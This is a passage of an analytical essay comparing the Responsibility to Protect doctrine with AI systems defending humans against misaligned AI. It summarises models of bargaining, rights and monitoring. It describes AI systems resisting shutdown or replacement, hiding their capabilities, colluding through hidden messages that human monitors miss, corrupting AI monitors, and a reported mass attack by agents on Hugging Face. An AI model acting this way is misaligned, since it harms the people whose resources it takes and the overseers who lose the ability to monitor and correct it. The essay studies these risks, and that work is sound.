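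The three parties to a mass atrocity have fairly clear counterparts in this scenario, but the Security Council does not:

| Role | In a mass atrocity | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Protected population | People under attack, often by their own government | Humans, or some group of them |
| Perpetrator | A government, army or militia | A misaligned AI system, or several acting together |
| Protector | A foreign state, an alliance or a UN force | AI systems that defend humans, whatever their reasons |
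| Authorising body | The Security Council | None exists; human governments or a group of strong AI systems might try to act as one |

The writers discussed below mostly reason from models of trade, bargaining and war, and do not draw the comparison with R2P. The comparison fits loosely in places. An AI perpetrator might begin as an outsider, such as a system that has escaped from its developer. But if people had handed their police forces, courts and power grids over to AI systems, the perpetrator would look more like the victims' own government, and might also be the system they would normally call for help.

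The harm might also fall outside R2P, which covers four atrocity crimes. AI systems that outbid humans for land and energy would probably commit none of them, even if people starved as a result.

### Why some AI systems might protect humans

The simplest reason for hope is that some AI systems might be aligned. In a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagined that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is on humans' side. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humans. Humans might also gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. They tentatively concluded that many systems would be safer than one, although humans could still die as bystanders in a long war between the systems.

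That argument works only if the chances are largely independent. With 20 systems and independent chances of 10 per cent, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 88 per cent. But a handful of companies train most of the leading systems by similar methods, and one company can run a huge number of copies of the same model. Nearly all of the systems might therefore be aligned, or nearly none, depending on whether those methods work. In the extreme case where all the systems turn out the same way, the probability that at least one is aligned stays at 10 per cent, however many systems there are.

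Misaligned systems might also defend humans for reasons of their own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case in which several AI systems compete to work with humans because they need human labour and infrastructure. The competition raises humans' share of resources, but only up to the value of what humans contribute. That value falls to zero once the AI systems can manage without humans, however many systems are competing.

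Even if humans were of no use to it, a misaligned system might defend them to keep a competitor from getting their land, power stations and data centres. India had a similar motive in 1971, since the war that rescued the people of East Pakistan also cut its main rival in two. But the system could also keep those resources from its competitor by taking them first, or it could agree to split them. Russia, Prussia and Austria dealt with their distrust of each other in the late eighteenth century by dividing Poland between them.

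Wanting to uphold a general rule against seizure seems a better motive for defending humans. Every AI system except the strongest has reason to want a rule that nobody may take what someone else holds, since otherwise it could be next. If the rule covers humans, an attack on them threatens everyone who relies on the rule, so even systems that give no weight to human interests might punish the attacker. In a related case, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that humans could live under it on income from what they own.

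The weak point of a protection scheme among AI systems is that it need not cover humans, just as the UN Charter's right of self-defence protects only member states. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AI systems might pay for police forces to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AI, as a step towards an AI government that could fight humans. Humans also differ from AI systems in ways that every party can see, which makes it easy to limit protection to AI systems.

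### Bargains that leave humans out

Some writers on AI safety expect misaligned AI systems to settle their differences at humans' expense. Suppose several such systems each control part of the world's computing and could all gain by seizing what humans hold. Each would worry that the others might cheat, but highly capable systems may have ways to deal with this that humans lack. They could show each other their code, so each could check what the others will do. They could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted average of their own and hand everything to it. They could hide messages in ordinary text where human monitors would miss them. If they reason in nearly the same way, each might even predict the others' choices well enough to conspire without communicating. Humans could not take part in such a deal, because no one can inspect a human's intentions in this way, and humans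 could not tell whether an AI system's offer was genuine.

The argument also holds without exotic technology. Powerful rivals often talk to each other more than to the weak party between them, and understand each other better. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments competing for Africa agreed on rules for claiming its territory, and no African ruler took part.

Critics can reply that good reasoners will agree on the facts but may still disagree about how to divide a prize. Many divisions would leave every party better off than fighting, but each party prefers a different one. It helps for systems to show each other their code only if each can prove that it runs that code on every machine it controls. Someone also has to build the joint successor, and each party could sabotage it before it takes over.

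AI systems that joined forces against humans would also have to deal with each other afterwards. The weakest of them would have just seen the others rob a weaker party, and would have good reason to think it was next. Siding with humans might be safer for that system than sharing the proceeds.

Any aligned systems could upset a deal among AI systems to divide up human property. If they held a tenth of all resources, the others would have to defeat them or get their consent, which would presumably require some protection for humans. The skills that would let AI systems divide up human property would also let them credibly promise to leave it alone. Coordination among AI systems is therefore dangerous mainly when no aligned system has much power and humans have nothing that the others would lose by attacking them. That is also when people would most need rivalry among AI systems to protect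 them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

One proposal is to give AI systems more reason to keep peace with humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist or escape, and the developer has reason to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

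Punishment would not deter such a system, which already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would do little either, because AI systems could not trust humans to keep honouring it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the basic private rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts could not enforce a pact in which humans and AI promise not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue, but they can enforce many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A side that attacked would lose all the future gains from trading.

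In their example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal works for AI systems of moderate power, by which they mean a wide range around human ability, but fails for a system that could defeat humans with almost no losses or risk and needs nothing from them. If the first systems that humans consider for rights are already that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to have no need for humans. Even one that did everything better than people might pay them for lesser tasks, so that it could use its scarce computing power for what it valued most. They accept that this argument fails if AI systems run short of something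 that people need to survive, such as energy.

The protection in their example weakens as the AI side becomes more likely to win and as war destroys less. If the AI side would win nine times out of ten, it can expect 72 per cent of the resources from war, and humans 8 per cent. If it were certain to win and the war destroyed only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect 99 per cent. Both sides would still gain from avoiding the war, but a settlement might leave humans with very little.

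Property rights could also help a moderate system reach the point where it no longer needs peace. Salib and Goldstein think that duties could reduce this risk. The law could bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or from buying weapons and political influence, and systems that broke these rules would lose money or the right to trade. The penalties would have to depend on how much a violation helped a system gain power, since it might do no immediate harm. These duties would have to be enforced, and here again a system has less reason to obey as it gets stronger.

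They treat all AI systems as a single player, so they do not ask whether one system would defend humans from another. Their proposal might still give some systems a reason to, because a system that earned its income by trading with humans would lose its customers if another system killed them. But an AI protector would also trade with other AI systems, and that trade might well be worth more. Western governments faced a similar choice over El Fasher and put their relations with the Emirates first.

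### What a protector would have to supply

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war. Mohseni concludes that a peaceful bargain would often leave humans worse off than they were before AI.

In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a certain share, *x*, to keep their former standard of living, and that share shrinks as AI makes resources more productive. If resources become three times as productive, humans need one-third of the total. He assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and makes no claim that they have feelings or wishes.

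Humans have two kinds of leverage over AI in the model. They can withhold work and infrastructure that AI depends on, and they can impose costs on it if bargaining fails. Mohseni writes θ for AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help, so its dependence is 1 − θ. He writes γ for the cost that humans can impose, as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare loses output on every unit it leaves to people, so it will give up at most what it would lose by refusing to deal. It will therefore accept a division that keeps humans above their former standard only if

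*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose humans need a third of all resources and AI is 90 per cent independent of them. Its dependence is worth 10 per cent, so the loss humans can impose must be more than about 23 per cent of what AI could produce. When AI no longer needs humans at all, the loss must be more than 33 per cent.

Mohseni does not discuss protectors, but a protector could impose that cost. An aligned AI system could do this for humans who no longer could, by destroying a third of an attacker's output or cutting it off from a third of the world's trade. The protector would not have to win the war, as long as the attacker would lose more by attacking humans than by leaving them their share.

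The protector would also have to keep growing, because the attacker's loss is measured as a fraction of what it can produce. If the attacker's capability rises tenfold and the damage the protector can do stays the same, a loss of 40 per cent falls to 4 per cent. The calculation could shift in humans' favour if AI made their resources much more productive, because they would then need a smaller share. If productivity rose tenfold, the 10 per cent dependence in the example would be almost enough without any protector.

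Meeting the condition only makes a good outcome possible. An AI with much more bargaining power can still push humans down towards what they would get if talks failed. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions in which humans could not impose costs and their only leverage was AI's dependence on them. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in about 62 per cent of them, but without any alignment, humans ended up above their former standard in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions and are not probabilities.

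A protector could also shield people directly. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have without an agreement, so the less humans would lose if talks failed, the better the terms they could get. If a protector could prevent all loss, humans would keep what they had even without a deal. Peacekeepers provided this kind of protection at the Amahoro stadium in Kigali, while NATO's threat over Goražde in 1995 mainly gave attackers more to lose.

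All this depends on AI becoming steadily less dependent on humans and harder to hurt, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. He also accepts that an AI with modest goals might leave people alone. If it can get what it wants without taking anything from them, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. His gloomier results mostly concern AI systems that can always use more resources to pursue their goals.

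Humans would also need some defence against their protector. Mohseni points out that laws might still protect people after they lose their own leverage, but the enforcer will be either another AI system, whose goals then matter, or a constraint built into the AI. He also calculates how much weight an AI with open-ended goals must give to human welfare, relative to its own output, once it no longer needs people. If humans need a third of all resources, the weight must be at least 84 per cent at a capability of 10 in his units and at least 98 per cent at a capability of 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 100 per cent as capability grows. A protector that cared only moderately about humans might therefore save them from its rivals and then keep most of the resources for itself.

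### When everyone prefers that someone else should pay

Having several AI systems that care about humans does not solve the problem, for much the same reason that a duty shared by all states often leads none of them to act. Mohseni considers systems that each decide how much of their resources to give to humans. Each system benefits when humans do well, even if another system provides the resources, so each prefers that another system give. Mohseni proves that a system gives only if every system that cares more about humans has already given all it has.

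Generous systems also grow more slowly because they keep less. If even one system with resources gives too little weight to humans, its share of the total grows until humans fall back to their former standard or below. Mohseni concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough.

But the systems in this result can only make gifts and cannot attack, punish or restrain one another. The result therefore shows that charity fails, without testing whether protection would. An aligned system that stopped a selfish one from growing would change the outcome. Mohseni deals with punishment separately.

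### Who polices the AI systems

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni calls the different versions variants. He assumes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and, when they do, take away a fraction σ of its resources, so it loses an average share of σ*q*. Misaligned variants spread whenever σ*q* is less than *x*, because they then lose a smaller share on average than aligned variants give up.

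Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10 per cent of their resources, monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants, and each one caught loses half its resources. Misaligned variants then keep 60 per cent on average while aligned variants keep 90 per cent, so the misaligned ones die out.

The result is less secure if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. In the model, misaligned monitors catch nobody, so if a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, the detection rate falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *z*). Misaligned variants start to win when σ*q*(1 − *z*) drops below *x*, which gives a tipping point at

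*z* = 1 − *x*/(σ*q*)

With the numbers above, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than three-quarters of the population and take over if they make up more. If monitors start out catching only 25 per cent, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.125, or 0.2, so misaligned variants take over if they make up more than a fifth of the population.

| Share left to humans | Detection rate with no misaligned monitors | Average loss for a misaligned variant | Tipping point |
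|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 40% | 75% misaligned |
| 10% | 25% | 12.5% | 20% misaligned |
| 10% | 15% | 7.5% | None; misaligned variants spread from any starting point |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 50% misaligned |

In the last row, aligned variants are twice as generous to humans, and the population becomes easier to corrupt. Greater generosity toward people therefore requires stronger policing.

Mohseni's main remedy is to draw monitors from outside the population they monitor. The UN's weapons searches in Kigali lacked this independence, because the Rwandan police took part in them. Outside monitors avoid the tipping point, but human monitors may catch less as AI systems become more capable. That alone could push the detection rate below 20 per cent, the point at which misaligned variants begin to spread in the example.

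There is little evidence of how AI systems behave when other AI systems do wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but declining falls well short of defending the target.

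### How well the parallel with R2P holds

States that stopped mass killings nearly always had a reason of their own, such as refugees, an attack on their territory or a rival to weaken. The leaders of outside powers were also human, like the victims, and their voters could see people like themselves on television, but that was not enough to make them send troops to Rwanda. An AI protector would have no such kinship with humans unless its training gave it something similar. Nobody could design the motives of Nyerere or Clinton, but developers have some influence over what AI systems pursue, even if they cannot yet control it reliably.

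An aligned protector might also be aligned with only some people. Salib and Goldstein note that two hostile groups of humans could each align an AI to their own interests, putting the two systems in conflict. R2P's problem of selectivity could also be worse with AI protectors, because some groups would have much more to offer them than others. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the computing that AI depends on. Without any alignment, the elite stays better off than before until AI is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs a high degree of alignment to do the same when AI is only half independent, though this assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose from conflict.

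Agreeing on who may authorise a rescue would be harder than it was in 2005. The Security Council can block a rescue, but governments at least recognise it and know how it votes. A council of the strongest AI systems would probably include some potential perpetrators, much as Rwanda's government sat on the Security Council during the genocide. Without any council, each system could claim to be rescuing humans whenever it wanted to attack a rival, as Russia claimed to be stopping genocide in Georgia and Ukraine. Human governments could try to authorise rescues themselves, but they might be unable to check whether a threat was real. A system that defeated the attacker in their name could also go on to rule, as the states that intervened in Libya to protect civilians went on to remove its government.

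The most serious difference may be in the relative strength of the two sides. In the successful cases, strong states intervened against much weaker ones, and the 2001 commission's tests would have ruled out war against a major power. An AI perpetrator could be as strong as any protector or stronger. If the two sides were equally strong, having an ally might not make humans any safer.

Such a war might also be hard to limit. Goldstein argues that human armies can agree on limits because both sides have similar things to protect, such as cities, civilians and prisoners. AI systems may have none of these, so they might have no obvious reason to spare those of humans. He is writing about war between AI and humans, but the same problem could arise in a war between AI systems that use human cities and power grids.

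Governments had plenty of warning before El Fasher fell, but there might be much less warning of an attack by an AI system. Mohseni argues that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every highly capable AI, including aligned ones, has reason to hide its ability. Protectors and perpetrators would then both look weaker than they are, and finding that an AI had hidden its ability would not show which it was.

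AI systems might also be too slow to defend humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first AI able to attack its rivals destroys them unless another has built a defence in time. The attacker wins if its preparation time is shorter than the second system's lag plus the time that system needs to build a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare but not one that takes 6. Any rescue of humans would face a similar race, as a rescue of the Tutsi would have in 1994.

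Outside states could always leave, and they sometimes did so at the worst moment, as Belgium did in Rwanda. AI systems that run on the same power grids and data centres as everyone else could not leave, so they would have a lasting stake in what happened. But people could not send them away either. Mohseni compares very unequal partnerships in nature with domestication, in which the weaker species survives on terms that the stronger one sets. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and cars had replaced them.

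### Terms that humans can still set

No population in the earlier cases chose its protector in advance. The Tutsi had no say in UNAMIR's mandate, and the people of Srebrenica had little influence over Resolution 836. Humans still build and own AI systems and supply most of what they run on, so for now they have the leverage to bargain over protection.

Mohseni's model suggests that this advantage will not last. In its two-period version, humans can halt AI development after the first period or let AI become more capable and independent. They halt if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides would benefit from continuing under the right terms. The AI could avoid this by committing early to a later division. But the commitment has to bind an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces it, and if humans negotiate it late, its terms will reflect how weak they have become. Goldstein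 sees the same difficulty in war, where a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

Making AI only partly aligned with human welfare may not help much. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, humans halt wastefully in 65 per cent of the cases he considers when AI gives no weight to their welfare, and in 86 per cent when it gives a weight of 0.8. The share rises because a fairly aligned AI treats humans so well in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight is nearly 1.

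Some preparations do not depend on the AI keeping a promise. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AI systems far more than people, since most ordinary computing uses simpler hardware. They also think an off-switch that worked only some of the time would be useful, because it would still make an attack risky. Mohseni wants people to preserve their ability to harm AI's interests, and to track how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power as well as its capabilities.

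Relying on a friendly AI could weaken the case for maintaining human safeguards. A promise of rescue might encourage people to build dangerous systems they would otherwise avoid, much as Kuperman argued that the prospect of intervention encourages rebellions. A protector might also ask humans to give up their off-switches, perhaps sincerely, because those switches threaten aligned systems too. The Bosniacs at Srebrenica accepted a similar bargain in 1993, when they agreed to disarm in return for UN protection.
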